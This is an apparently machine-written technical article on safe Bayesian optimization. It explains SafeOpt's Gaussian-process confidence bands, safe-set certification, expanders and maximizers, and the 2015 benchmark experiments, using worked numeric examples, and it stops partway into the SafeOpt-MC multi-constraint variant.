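# Safe Bayesian optimization with SafeOpt and its successor algorithms

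## Optimization when no trial may be unsafe

Safe Bayesian optimization methods tune a real system by trial and error while keeping every trial safe with high probability. They suit problems where no reliable formula predicts the outcome of a setting and each trial takes time or causes wear. They use a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next setting, and they consider only settings that they can certify as safe under that model. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) began this line of work by introducing the SafeOpt algorithm.

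One application is spinal cord stimulation, in which implanted electrodes can help a paralysed patient regain movement. A bad stimulation pattern is often painful and can set back rehabilitation. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) ran 564 trials over ten weeks with a tetraplegic patient, searching for patterns on a 32-channel electrode that improved grip. They report that the algorithm tried no unsafe pattern and that after about 400 trials its patterns did better than the physicians' best choice. The study had only one patient, and the method assumed that the patient's response to stimulation did not improve over time, so ordinary recovery could account for part of the gain.

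In the other standard example, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two gains of the position controller on a small commercial quadrotor. Each trial was a one-metre move lasting five seconds, scored on tracking error and control effort. They could not compute good gains because the on-board controller was proprietary and they had no model of its dynamics or delays. The grid held 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which were certain to crash the vehicle. The search started from gains that flew badly but stably, and in 30 trials it found a smooth, fast response without falling below the safety threshold.

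### The problem

Let D be the set of allowed settings and f(x) the unknown performance at setting x. A trial of setting xₜ returns a noisy reading yₜ = f(xₜ) + noise. The task is to find the x in D with the largest f(x) while keeping f(xₜ) ≥ h at every trial t, where h is the safety threshold. The original version of SafeOpt uses the same function for performance and safety. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) describes a general form in which safety can depend on separate functions, each with its own threshold, and the user may allow a limited number of failures, which is zero in this section.

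Because readings are noisy, no method can guarantee with certainty that every trial will be safe. The usual guarantee is whole-run safety, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in the entire run is unsafe. Constrained Bayesian optimization in its usual form requires only that the final answer be feasible, which is a much weaker condition because the search may try any number of unsafe settings along the way.

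Guaranteeing safety over a whole run is also stricter than keeping the risk small at each trial. If every trial carried an independent 5% risk, a run of 30 would have a 79% chance of at least one unsafe trial. To compare their method fairly with one that controls risk only step by step, Sui and colleagues had to divide the allowed failure probability of 0.1 by the number of trials, which made the other method so cautious that it missed the optimum.

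All of this accounts for harm only through f and h. Berkenkamp and his co-authors set a threshold on flight performance because unstable controllers typically score much worse over a long enough flight. This is a sensible proxy, but a setting that scores well while causing damage the score doesn't measure would still count as safe.

### Predicting settings that nobody has tried

To certify an untried setting, an algorithm needs a prediction for it and a measure of how far off the prediction could be. Gaussian-process regression supplies both. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. It gives each setting a normal distribution of possible values and correlates the values at different settings. Before any data are collected, the mean is usually zero everywhere. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two settings. It is large for settings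 whose values should be close and shrinks as they move apart. A common choice in one dimension is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which has a length-scale of one. A shorter length-scale lets f change more abruptly.

After some trials, the mean and variance of the prediction at any x are

μ(x) = κ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − κ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ κ(x)

Here y is the vector of readings, K is the matrix of kernel values between every pair of tried settings, κ(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each tried setting, λ is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at its value before any data and falls by an amount that depends on which settings were tried but not on the readings.

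This example uses the kernel above and invented numbers: noise variance 0.1, safety threshold h = 0, and one trial at x = 0 that returns 1.5. With a single trial, the formulas reduce to μ(x) = 1.5·k(x, 0)/1.1 and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.1, which give the values below. The last two columns are the mean minus and plus two standard deviations.

| Setting x | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
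|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.82 | −0.80 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 | 2.02 |

The mean at x = 0 is below the reading of 1.5 because part of that reading may be noise. At x = 0.5 the lower bound is still above the threshold, so that setting can be certified as safe even though it is untested. At x = 1 the lower bound is too low, and at x = 3 the trial gives almost no information. Suppose a second trial, at x = 0.5, returns 1.6. The prediction at x = 1 becomes 1.23 with a standard deviation of 0.52, which raises the lower bound to 0.20, so x = 1 is certified too. Safe Bayesian optimization expands the set of certified settings through steps like this one.

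The method depends heavily on the kernel, which a person has to choose. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and his co-authors set the length-scale of both gains to 0.05 because they thought a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain could greatly alter performance. They advise erring towards short length-scales and large assumed noise. This requires more trials, since each one then certifies a smaller area around it as safe.

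### From a prediction to a guarantee

The confidence band is the interval from the lower bound ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) to the upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x). The band multiplier β is 2 in the example. Some papers, including the one that introduced SafeOpt, write this multiplier as √β. If f stays within the band and an algorithm tries only settings with ℓ(x) ≥ h, no trial is unsafe.

So everything rests on the band, and it has to hold in a demanding sense. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, state the requirement as

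P[ ℓₜ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ uₜ(x) for all x in D and all t ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ

The familiar rule that two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases applies to one setting at one moment, which is a much weaker guarantee than this one. The GP also treats f as random, whereas the quadrotor has one fixed performance function, and the chance in the formula comes only from noise in the readings. Deriving a band that holds for a fixed f from the GP requires some prior knowledge of f.

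What it needs to know is how rough f is relative to the kernel, and the RKHS norm measures that (the letters stand for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that a kernel can build). Picture f as a sum of bumps, each a copy of the kernel centred at some setting cᵢ with weight aᵢ. Then

‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ)

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. With the example's kernel, any function that falls from +1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 0.5 has a norm of at least 4.1, while a function that falls by the same amount over three units can have a norm of 1.4. The theory assumes a known upper limit B on this norm, and a larger B makes the band wider. Few engineers could name a value of B for their own machine, which becomes a serious difficulty later.

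The Lipschitz constant L is easier to picture. It caps how fast f can change per unit of distance d:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′)

If L = 2 in the example, the lower bound of 0.76 at x = 0 means every setting within 0.38 of that point is safe, because f cannot drop to zero over a shorter distance. The original SafeOpt certifies settings this way. The quadrotor version dropped L and relied on the GP's lower bounds alone, since the user would also have to guess L.

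Information gain, written γ, is the most information about f that a given number of trials can provide under the chosen kernel. For trials at a set A of settings, with K_A their matrix of kernel values, the information is ½ log det(I + K_A/λ), and γ is the largest value this can take for any set of that size. One trial in the example provides 1.20 in natural-log units. A second trial at x = 0.5 adds only 0.68, because the first already provided much of the information about f near there, whereas a second trial far away adds another 1.20. Under a smooth kernel, the information added by each further trial shrinks quickly, so γ grows slowly. γ appears in the formulas for β and in the bounds on how many trials a search needs.

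### Why ordinary optimistic search tries unsafe settings

Standard Bayesian optimization uses the same model without the restriction to certified settings. A well-studied version is GP-UCB, short for Gaussian-process upper confidence bound, which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analysed in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. At each step it tries the setting with the highest upper bound:

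xₜ = argmax over x in D of μ(x) + βσ(x)

A setting can score highly because it looks good or because little is known about it, so the rule balances exploitation and exploration without any added mechanism. Srinivas and his co-authors proved that, for common kernels, its average shortfall per trial from the best setting goes to zero. The rule is a very good method for finding the optimum.

It also favors settings where the model is uncertain, and those can't be assumed safe. In the table, the upper bound is highest near x = 1, so GP-UCB tries that setting next, although the model gives it about a 16% chance of lying below the threshold. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and his co-authors note that an ordinary search would have begun with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain. That corner of the grid is farthest from the known gains, and the controller there is unstable.

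Sui and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they replayed recorded data in their 2015 paper. The algorithms recommended films to a user whose ratings were on file, with the average rating as the threshold and *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given top marks, as the starting point. GP-UCB's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold. GP-UCB also crossed the threshold fairly quickly on data from rats with spinal injuries, which covered 126 electrode configurations. This is expected, because a rule that minimises the long-run shortfall should accept a few poor trials early on if they are informative. A poor film recommendation wastes an evening, but a poor trial on a quadrotor may destroy it.

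An algorithm that may try only certified settings needs a safe place to start. Before any data, the band in the example runs from −2 to 2 everywhere, so no setting clears the threshold and the algorithm has nothing it may try. Changing the band's width does not help while the mean is zero and the threshold is at zero or above. The user must therefore supply a safe seed S₀, at least one setting already known to be safe, such as the gains the quadrotor flew with or a therapy that clinicians have studied well. The seed must also clear the threshold by some margin. Berkenkamp et al. point out that a threshold equal to the performance of the starting gains would leave no room to certify their neighbours.

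Besides a seed, the search needs some limit on how abruptly f changes, set through the kernel, L, or both, so that a trial gives evidence about neighbouring settings. Without that limit, even a thousand safe trials could not rule out an unsafe setting right beside them, and the search could never leave the settings it started from.

These two requirements also limit what any such method can find. If a band of unsafe settings separates the best setting from the seed, a search that moves by small certified steps will not cross it, so the theory measures success against the best setting reachable from S₀. More recent work still depends on the seed. The algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) assumes a non-empty safe seed, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), on tuning mobile networks, warns that a poor seed combined with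 cautious exploration can leave the search stuck where it started.

### Where the subject came from

Safe Bayesian optimization draws on several older fields. Bandit research, which goes back to Herbert Robbins in 1952, studies how to choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, and GP-UCB came out of it. Bayesian optimization developed separately. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) traces it from Harold Kushner's work of 1964 to a first use on robot hardware, for a walking gait, in 2007. Level-set estimation looks for the boundary where a function crosses a threshold, but its methods sample on both sides, including the side that would be unsafe here. Before 2015, research on safe exploration in control and reinforcement learning already tried to prevent harm, for instance by allowing a robot only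 those policies from which it could recover. That problem is harder because each action changes the state of the system. Sui and colleagues give this as the reason the earlier algorithms were more complicated and lacked convergence proofs. Their own method treats each trial as a fresh evaluation of one fixed function, which allowed them to prove both safety and convergence.

The algorithms that followed mostly relax one of SafeOpt's restrictions. SafeOpt-MC handles several safety functions, and StageOpt separates enlarging the safe set from optimizing within it. GoOSE adds a safety layer to other algorithms, while LineBO searches along lines to handle many parameters. GoSafe uses a backup controller to reach safe regions disconnected from the seed, and LoSBO does not require the bound on the RKHS norm.

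## How SafeOpt chooses its trials

Until the user stops it, SafeOpt repeatedly updates the confidence band, determines which settings it can certify as safe, selects the certified settings worth trying, and tries the one with the most uncertain value. The user supplies the set D of allowed settings, a GP with its kernel and noise level, the Lipschitz constant L, the safe seed S₀ and the threshold h. D must be finite, so the user must put any continuous parameter on a grid first.

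An invented example illustrates each step with six settings, numbered 0 to 5 and spaced one unit apart on a line. The threshold is h = 0, the Lipschitz constant is L = 1, and the safe seed contains only setting 2.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value f | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.95 |

Setting 0 is unsafe, the other five are safe, and setting 5 is the best. Neighbouring values never differ by more than 1, so L = 1 is a correct limit. SafeOpt has only noisy readings of these values and the confidence intervals computed from them. The intervals in this example are also invented, but each contains the true value, as the theory requires.

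### Confidence intervals that only narrow

Let Qₜ(x) be the GP's confidence interval at x in round t, based on all earlier trials. SafeOpt does not use this interval directly. It keeps only the part that overlaps with all the intervals from earlier rounds:

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x)

The interval Cₜ(x) runs from the lower bound ℓₜ(x) to the upper bound uₜ(x), and its width is wₜ(x) = uₜ(x) − ℓₜ(x). Each interval lies inside the previous one, so the lower bound never falls, and the upper bound and width never increase.

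The lower bound of the GP's own interval can fall between trials, because the band multiplier β usually grows with the number of trials and a few low readings can pull the mean down. Suppose the interval at setting 3 is [1.6, 2.2] and the next few readings change the GP's interval to [0.9, 2.0]. If SafeOpt adopted the new interval, the lower bound would fall from 1.6 to 0.9, and any neighbour whose certificate depended on the higher figure would lose it. SafeOpt instead intersects the two intervals to get [1.6, 2.0], which keeps the old lower bound and takes the new upper bound. According to *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), SafeOpt does this because it needs a safe set that never shrinks.

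Intersecting the confidence intervals from successive rounds doesn't lower the probability that the whole-run guarantee holds. The guarantee already requires every interval in every round to contain f, and if f(x) lies in all the intervals at x, it also lies in their intersection. The drawback is that later, better intervals can't correct an early one that is wrong. If two intervals at x don't overlap, their intersection is empty, which proves that at least one of them misses f(x).

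SafeOpt uses the safe seed S₀ to set the starting intervals. For a setting in S₀, C₀ is [h, ∞) because its value is at least h. For every other setting, C₀ is the whole real line.

### Certifying settings

The safe set in round t is

Sₜ = all x′ in D for which some x in Sₜ₋₁ has ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Each setting in the current safe set thus vouches for every setting within a radius of (ℓₜ(x) − h)/L.

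At the start of the example, the lower bound and radius at setting 2 are both 0, so the safe set contains only setting 2 and the first trial has to go there. SafeOpt has to repeat that trial until the lower bound reaches 1, because the nearest settings are one unit away. Suppose that after several trials the interval at setting 2 is [1.2, 1.8]. The radius is now 1.2, so settings 1 and 3 join the safe set. Settings 0 and 4 are two units away and stay out.

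Overestimating L wastes trials or stops the search from expanding, while underestimating it can break the safety guarantee. With L = 2, the radius would be 0.6. Certifying a neighbour would require a lower bound of 2, which is impossible because f(2) is 1.5, so the search would stay at setting 2 forever. With L = 0.5, the radius would be 2.4, and SafeOpt would immediately certify setting 0, which is unsafe.

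Once a setting enters the safe set, it stays there. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, prove this by induction for a version of the algorithm with several safety functions. A setting x′ enters because some x already in the safe set has a high enough lower bound. That lower bound can't fall, and x stays in the set for the same reason, as does each earlier setting back to the seed, whose lower bound starts at h. So x′ passes the same test in every later round. Fiedler and colleagues make this explicit in their restatement of the algorithm by adding Sₜ₋₁ to the formula for Sₜ.

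SafeOpt therefore cannot withdraw a certificate. If a certified setting turned out to be unsafe, repeated readings would eventually push its upper bound below h. It would stay in the safe set but fail both of the tests that make a setting eligible for a trial, so SafeOpt would not try it again, although the unsafe trials would already have happened.

### Expanders and maximizers

SafeOpt only tries certified settings that could either enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best setting in it. A simpler rule would try the most uncertain setting in the whole safe set, but Berkenkamp and colleagues reject it as wasteful because it uses trials to learn the function even where it doesn't matter for the task.

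For expansion, it counts how many new settings a trial at x might certify:

gₜ(x) = number of x′ in D outside Sₜ with uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The set of expanders Gₜ contains every x in Sₜ with gₜ(x) > 0. The formula for gₜ is the certification rule with the upper bound in place of the lower bound, so an expander is a setting that would let SafeOpt certify at least one new setting if its value turned out to be as high as the band allows. This optimism adds no risk because every expander is already in the safe set.

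The maximizers are

Mₜ = all x in Sₜ with uₜ(x) ≥ the largest ℓₜ in Sₜ

When searching for the best setting, SafeOpt can ignore any setting whose upper bound is below another setting's lower bound.

In the example, let the intervals be [0.3, 1.1] at setting 1, [1.2, 1.8] at setting 2 and [0.9, 2.4] at setting 3. The safe set is {1, 2, 3}.

- Setting 1 is an expander, because 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 is above the threshold and setting 0 lies one unit away. It is not a maximizer, since its upper bound of 1.1 is below the lower bound of 1.2 at setting 2.
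- Setting 2 is a maximizer. It is not an expander, because the nearest uncertified settings are two units away and 1.8 − 2 is negative.
- Setting 3 is both. It might certify setting 4 (2.4 − 1 = 1.4) and even setting 5 (2.4 − 2 = 0.4).

So G = {1, 3} and M = {2, 3}. The count gₜ is 1 for setting 1 and 2 for setting 3, but SafeOpt checks only whether it is above zero. A setting that might add fifty others to the safe set therefore gets no priority over a setting that might add one.

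### The widest interval wins

The next trial is

xₜ = argmax over x in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ of wₜ(x)

The widths in the example are 0.8 at setting 1, 0.6 at setting 2 and 1.5 at setting 3, so SafeOpt tries setting 3. After the trial it updates the GP and starts the next round.

Once a setting is in G or M, only its uncertainty counts, not its predicted mean, so an expander with a low mean and a wide interval is chosen over a maximizer with a high mean and a narrow one. Sui and colleagues describe the rule as balancing two aims, since reducing uncertainty among the expanders eventually enlarges the safe set and reducing it among the maximizers locates the best setting. There is no weight to tune between them. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that, with common kernels, the early trials go almost entirely to exploration, because the most uncertain settings typically lie on the edge of the safe set, far from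 the data. When readings at the edge come back close to the threshold, the algorithm starts switching between expanders and maximizers.

An accuracy ε chosen by the user gives a stopping rule. SafeOpt can stop when

max over x in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ of wₜ(x) ≤ ε

and it then returns the setting in the safe set with the highest lower bound. Nothing else in the algorithm depends on ε. Choosing the highest lower bound instead of the highest mean is a cautious way to pick the answer, since it favors settings whose value is well established.

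### The example to the end

The table continues the example with ε = 0.25. Each row gives only the intervals that changed, and some rows stand for several trials.

| New intervals | Safe set | G | M | Next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: [0.3, 1.1], 2: [1.2, 1.8], 3: [0.9, 2.4] | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | 3 (width 1.5) |
| 3: [1.6, 2.2], 4: [0.4, 2.0] | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} | 4 (width 1.6) |
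| 4: [0.7, 1.2] | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 3, 4} | {2, 3} | 1 (width 0.8) |
| 1: [0.4, 0.8] | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {3, 4} | {2, 3} | 2 or 3 (width 0.6) |
| 2: [1.4, 1.7], 3: [1.75, 1.98], 4: [0.8, 0.99] | {1, 2, 3, 4} | empty | {3} | none (width 0.23) |

In the second row, the lower bound at setting 3 has risen to 1.6, which is more than the one unit to setting 4, so setting 4 joins the safe set. Setting 4 has no readings yet and its interval is wide, so SafeOpt tries it next.

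The third row shows a drawback of the rule. SafeOpt now tries setting 1, which is already known to be worse than setting 2, because a value of 1 or more there would certify setting 0. The true value is 0.6, so that can't happen, but SafeOpt can't rule it out until the upper bound falls below 1. In the last row, setting 1 has the widest interval in the safe set, at 0.4, but SafeOpt doesn't try it because another trial of setting 1 could neither certify setting 0 nor show that setting 1 is the best.

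In the table, the safe set stays the same from the second row on, and G and M only lose members. Upper bounds fall, so a setting that fails the expander test keeps failing it. A setting is a maximizer only if its upper bound reaches the largest lower bound, which rises as the upper bounds fall, so a setting that drops out of M also stays out. When the safe set grows, as it does between the first and second rows, G and M can gain members, since a newly certified setting may itself be an expander or a maximizer. Sui and colleagues therefore describe a run as a series of stages. Within a stage, the safe set is fixed and the uncertainty in G and M falls. The stage ends when SafeOpt has enough evidence to certify a new setting. The proof that the search succeeds relies on a limit to how long a stage can last.

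A stage can still take many trials. With the noise variance of 0.1 and band multiplier of 2 from the earlier one-trial example, if trials at other settings gave no information about setting 3, narrowing its band to a width of 0.23 would take about 30 trials, as many as the whole quadrotor run. In their experiments, Sui and colleagues ran the algorithms for a fixed number of trials.

### How far the search can get

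SafeOpt returns setting 3, with a true value of 1.9. Setting 5 is safe and slightly better at 1.95, but SafeOpt never certifies it. To do so, it would need a lower bound of at least 1 at setting 4 or at least 2 at setting 3. The true values are 0.95 at setting 4 and 1.9 at setting 3, and no lower bound can exceed the true value as long as the band contains it.

To make the benchmark of the best reachable setting exact, Sui and colleagues ask what a search could certify if it knew f up to an error of ε at every setting in a set S. The one-step reachability operator is

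R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x in D : some x′ in S has f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h }

Applying the one-step reachability operator repeatedly, starting from the safe seed S₀, enlarges the set until it stops changing. The final set is the reachable set, R̄_ε(S₀), and the benchmark is the highest value of f in it.

In the example with ε = 0.25, the first application adds settings 1 and 3 to the seed, because 1.5 − 0.25 − 1 is positive. The second adds setting 4, because 1.9 − 0.25 − 1 is positive. The third adds nothing, because the value at setting 1 is too low to show that setting 0 is safe, and the values at settings 3 and 4 are too low to show that setting 5 is safe. The reachable set is {1, 2, 3, 4} and the benchmark is 1.9, which SafeOpt achieved.

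The reachable set is the same for any ε up to 0.5, but at ε = 0.6 it is just the seed, because 1.5 − 0.6 − 1 is negative and the first step fails. A real run may go beyond the reachable set for its ε, since SafeOpt can happen to learn a value more accurately than ε. But Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, if the band holds, it can't go beyond the set for ε = 0.

The grid's spacing also affects which settings SafeOpt can reach. Suppose the parameter is continuous and the user adds a setting at 4.5. Since f rises by exactly 1 between settings 4 and 5, the most that L allows, its value at 4.5 must be 1.45. Setting 4 can certify 4.5, because 0.95 − 0.5 is positive, and 4.5 can then certify 5. SafeOpt can therefore find setting 5 on a half-unit grid, so the barrier came from the coarse grid. A finer grid takes more computation, because in each round SafeOpt compares every certified setting with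 every uncertified one. For a grid of 2,500 settings that can be up to about 1.5 million pairs, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

No grid helps SafeOpt get past a stretch of unsafe settings, a case that GoSafe addresses. Sui and colleagues write that no algorithm that learns f only up to ε can certify anything outside the reachable set. This is true if only the Lipschitz constant L relates the values of f at different settings. The kernel also relates them, and a variant in the same paper uses it to certify settings directly.

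### Certifying by the lower bound alone

The variant changes one condition. A setting x′ joins the safe set if either test passes:

max{ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′), ℓₜ(x′) } ≥ h

The second term is the GP's own lower bound at x′, which doesn't depend on L. It can certify more or less than the Lipschitz test, depending on L. In the earlier one-trial example with L = 2, the Lipschitz test certified settings up to 0.38 from the tried one, while the lower bounds alone stay above zero up to a distance of about 0.56. With L = 1, the Lipschitz test would certify up to 0.76.

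Sui and colleagues say that this version expands more aggressively, is less sensitive to the choice of L and may perform better in some applications. They can prove a similar guarantee for it, but with a worse limit on the number of trials. They also say that in practice one can set L to infinity, which removes the Lipschitz test and leaves only the confidence intervals. In the six-setting example, setting 5 could then join the safe set if readings at 3 and 4 raised the GP's lower bound at 5 above zero, which depends on the kernel.

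With an infinite L, though, the original test would find no expanders, because uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) is below any threshold for every other setting x′. In their quadrotor work, Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that expanders are harder to define without a Lipschitz constant, and they replace the test with one that checks whether a new, optimistic reading would certify more settings. Most later work in robotics followed them, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still certifies settings by the lower bound and uses maximizers and expanders.

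Without the Lipschitz constant L, the reachable set also needs a new definition. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines it as the settings reachable from the seed under every well-behaved GP.

It is debatable whether dropping L is progress. Setting L to infinity removes a number users have to guess, but everything then depends on the kernel and the band. The combined test certifies a setting if either condition holds, so a mistake in L or in the kernel is enough to let an unsafe setting in. Fiedler and colleagues keep L in their versions of the algorithm, arguing that a known limit on the rate of change is extra knowledge the algorithm should use. That seems right for a machine whose engineers know how quickly its behaviour can change. L adds little protection where it would be a guess made after the kernel is chosen.

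### Why a greedy rule gets stuck

The expanders are the part of SafeOpt that looks most expendable. A simpler algorithm would keep the safe set and then apply GP-UCB inside it, always trying the certified setting with the highest upper bound:

xₜ = argmax over x in Sₜ of μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x)

Sui and colleagues call this SAFE-UCB and use it for comparison. It certifies settings exactly as SafeOpt does, so it is just as safe. It does well on the six settings. It favors setting 3 from the start, uses its trials on settings 3 and 4, and never tries setting 1.

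SAFE-UCB can fail when it has to try a mediocre setting before it can certify the best one as safe. Suppose that in the example setting 1 is instead worth 1.2 and setting 0 is worth 2.1, so that setting 0 is safe and the best. To certify it, the search has to raise the lower bound at setting 1 to at least 1. Suppose the interval at setting 1 is [0.7, 1.7]. The upper bound at setting 3 stays at or above its true value of 1.9, so with a fixed band multiplier SAFE-UCB never tries setting 1. Unless trials at other settings raise the lower bound at setting 1, it stays at about 0.7 and SAFE-UCB settles on setting 3. SafeOpt counts setting 1 as an expander, because 1.7 − 1 is positive, and keeps trying it when its interval is the widest. Once the lower bound reaches 1, setting 0 joins the safe set and SafeOpt can find the value of 2.1.

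Ordinary GP-UCB doesn't have this problem, since it can try any setting at any time. Under the safety restriction, trying a poor setting can be useful because it may show that other settings are safe. A method that follows the local gradient has a similar weakness. In one run by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the seed is at a local optimum, where a gradient method would have stayed, but their version of SafeOpt goes on to find the best reachable value.

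### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and SAFE-UCB on synthetic functions and on two sets of recorded data.

For the synthetic test they drew 100 random functions from a GP with zero mean and a squared-exponential kernel, the same bell-shaped family as in the earlier example. Each function covered the unit square on a 50 × 50 grid. For every function they picked 100 random starting points above the threshold and ran the algorithms from each one for 100 trials. That makes 10,000 runs for each algorithm, and each run could try at most 4% of the grid. They estimated L from the gradients of several functions drawn from the same GP. The measure of success was

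rₜ = f*₀ − max over i ≤ t of f(xᵢ)

where f*₀ is the best value in the reachable set for ε = 0. This is the shortfall of the best setting tried so far.

SafeOpt had a smaller average shortfall than SAFE-UCB. According to the paper, this was because SAFE-UCB, as described above, got stuck at a local optimum in some runs when it failed to expand past poor boundary settings with values slightly above the threshold. The shortfall of GP-UCB was negative because it could leave the reachable set and found better settings outside it. It also tried a number of unsafe settings, while the other two algorithms were very unlikely to do so.

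This test was meant to check the theory under ideal conditions. The functions came from the same GP that the algorithms used as their model, and L came from functions of the same kind. Someone tuning a real machine has neither advantage. The paper doesn't report how many trials were unsafe, so the failure rate can't be compared with a promised δ. Fiedler and colleagues point out that it also omits the exact experimental settings, and they infer that the band multiplier was a rule of thumb, not the one in the theorem. If so, the experiments show how a practical version of SafeOpt behaves but provide little evidence about the guarantee.

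The film test used the MovieLens-100k data, which contains ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. Each film was a setting. Sui and colleagues set aside some users for training and used matrix factorization to describe each film and each training user by 20 numbers, so that the dot product of the two descriptions approximates the user's rating of the film. They fitted a normal distribution to the training users' descriptions and used it as the prior for a new user. Under this model, a user's ratings form a GP with a linear kernel, which gives similar predictions for films with similar descriptions. The algorithms ran for 300 trials and could recommend only films that the user had rated.

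Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so all three algorithms found a top-rated film quickly and the shortfall was not useful for comparing them. Sui and colleagues instead compared how much of the reachable set each algorithm explored before its first unsafe recommendation. GP-UCB made an unsafe recommendation considerably sooner than the others. When they let the runs continue, GP-UCB sampled practically the whole reachable set, but its recommendations had a lower average rating and varied more. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB made unsafe recommendations very rarely.

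SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB made similar recommendations for the user who began with *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, while SAFE-UCB suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. All eight suggestions scored above the threshold. SafeOpt's suggestions were slightly more adventurous, and it reached slightly more films over the whole test.

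For the rat data, researchers had stimulated the spinal cord and recorded the electrical activity of the lower-limb muscles, where a stronger response was better. The data covered 351 stimulations across 126 configurations, each described by four numbers that gave the positions of the cathode and the anode. Sui and colleagues fitted a squared-exponential kernel with a separate length-scale for each number, and again ran 300 trials with and without stopping at the first violation. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set, and their average responses were close to each other and clearly better than GP-UCB's.

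This test used existing recordings, so no rat received a stimulation chosen by SafeOpt. The kernel came from the same recordings, which gave the model information about how quickly the response changes between configurations that a clinician would not have for a new patient. The test also had more than twice as many trials as configurations, which allows more exploration than most experiments on a living patient would.

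SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB performed almost equally well on both real datasets. Because both algorithms use the safe set, these results support it much more than they support expanders and the widest-interval rule. The evidence for those two comes from the synthetic functions and from the argument that a greedy search can get stuck.

SafeOpt did worse in a later repeat of the film test. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) used the same data, the same kind of kernel and 20 numbers per film, but counted any rating below 4 as unsafe, instead of any below the average. It covered the 10 test users with the most ratings, with 100 recommendations each, and assumed a bound of 3 on the RKHS norm because the true one could not be determined. SafeOpt recommended films below the threshold, missing its target of no violations. The paper attributes this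 to a mismatch between the algorithm's assumptions and the users' real ratings. The repeat was also harder in one respect, because each search started from a film that the user had rated exactly 4, which left the seed no margin above the threshold.

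## SafeOpt-MC and several safety constraints

In the film test, the rating was both the quantity to maximize and the measure of safety. On a machine, performance and safety are usually measured separately. A robot may score well for crossing a room quickly even though its path passes a few centimetres from an obstacle. A controller with high gains may follow its target closely on average but overshoot and demand more than the motors can deliver. A threshold on the score can't screen out such settings because they score well.

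Berkenkamp and colleagues developed SafeOpt-MC for this problem (MC stands for multiple constraints). Their paper came out in 2016 and appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2021. It separates the objective f from q safety functions:

maximize f(x) over x in D, subject to gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, q

From here on, g means a safety function, not the count in SafeOpt's expander test. Subtracting each function's threshold makes zero the limit for all of them. For the obstacle, g could be the smallest distance between robot and obstacle along the path, minus the required clearance. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, f can be the data rate per user of a mobile network and g the share of users with a good enough signal. All the functions are unknown, and each trial returns a noisy reading of every one. The seed must satisfy all the constraints. A user who wants a minimum performance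 can add f minus that minimum as another constraint.

### Certifying a setting on every constraint

Each function has its own confidence band, with bounds ℓᵢ and uᵢ. SafeOpt-MC builds its safe set as follows:

Sₜ = all x′ in D such that, for every constraint i, some x in Sₜ₋₁ has ℓᵢ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0

The evidence for different constraints can come from different settings. Suppose a robot has four speed settings, one unit apart, and L = 1. Settings 1 and 2 are in the safe set. The lower bound on clearance is 2.3 at setting 1 and 0.4 at setting 2, and the lower bound on spare motor torque is 0.9 at setting 1 and 1.2 at setting 2. Setting 3 can be certified only by using both settings, because it passes on clearance from setting 1 (2.3 − 2 = 0.3) and on torque from setting 2 (1.2 − 1 = 0.2).

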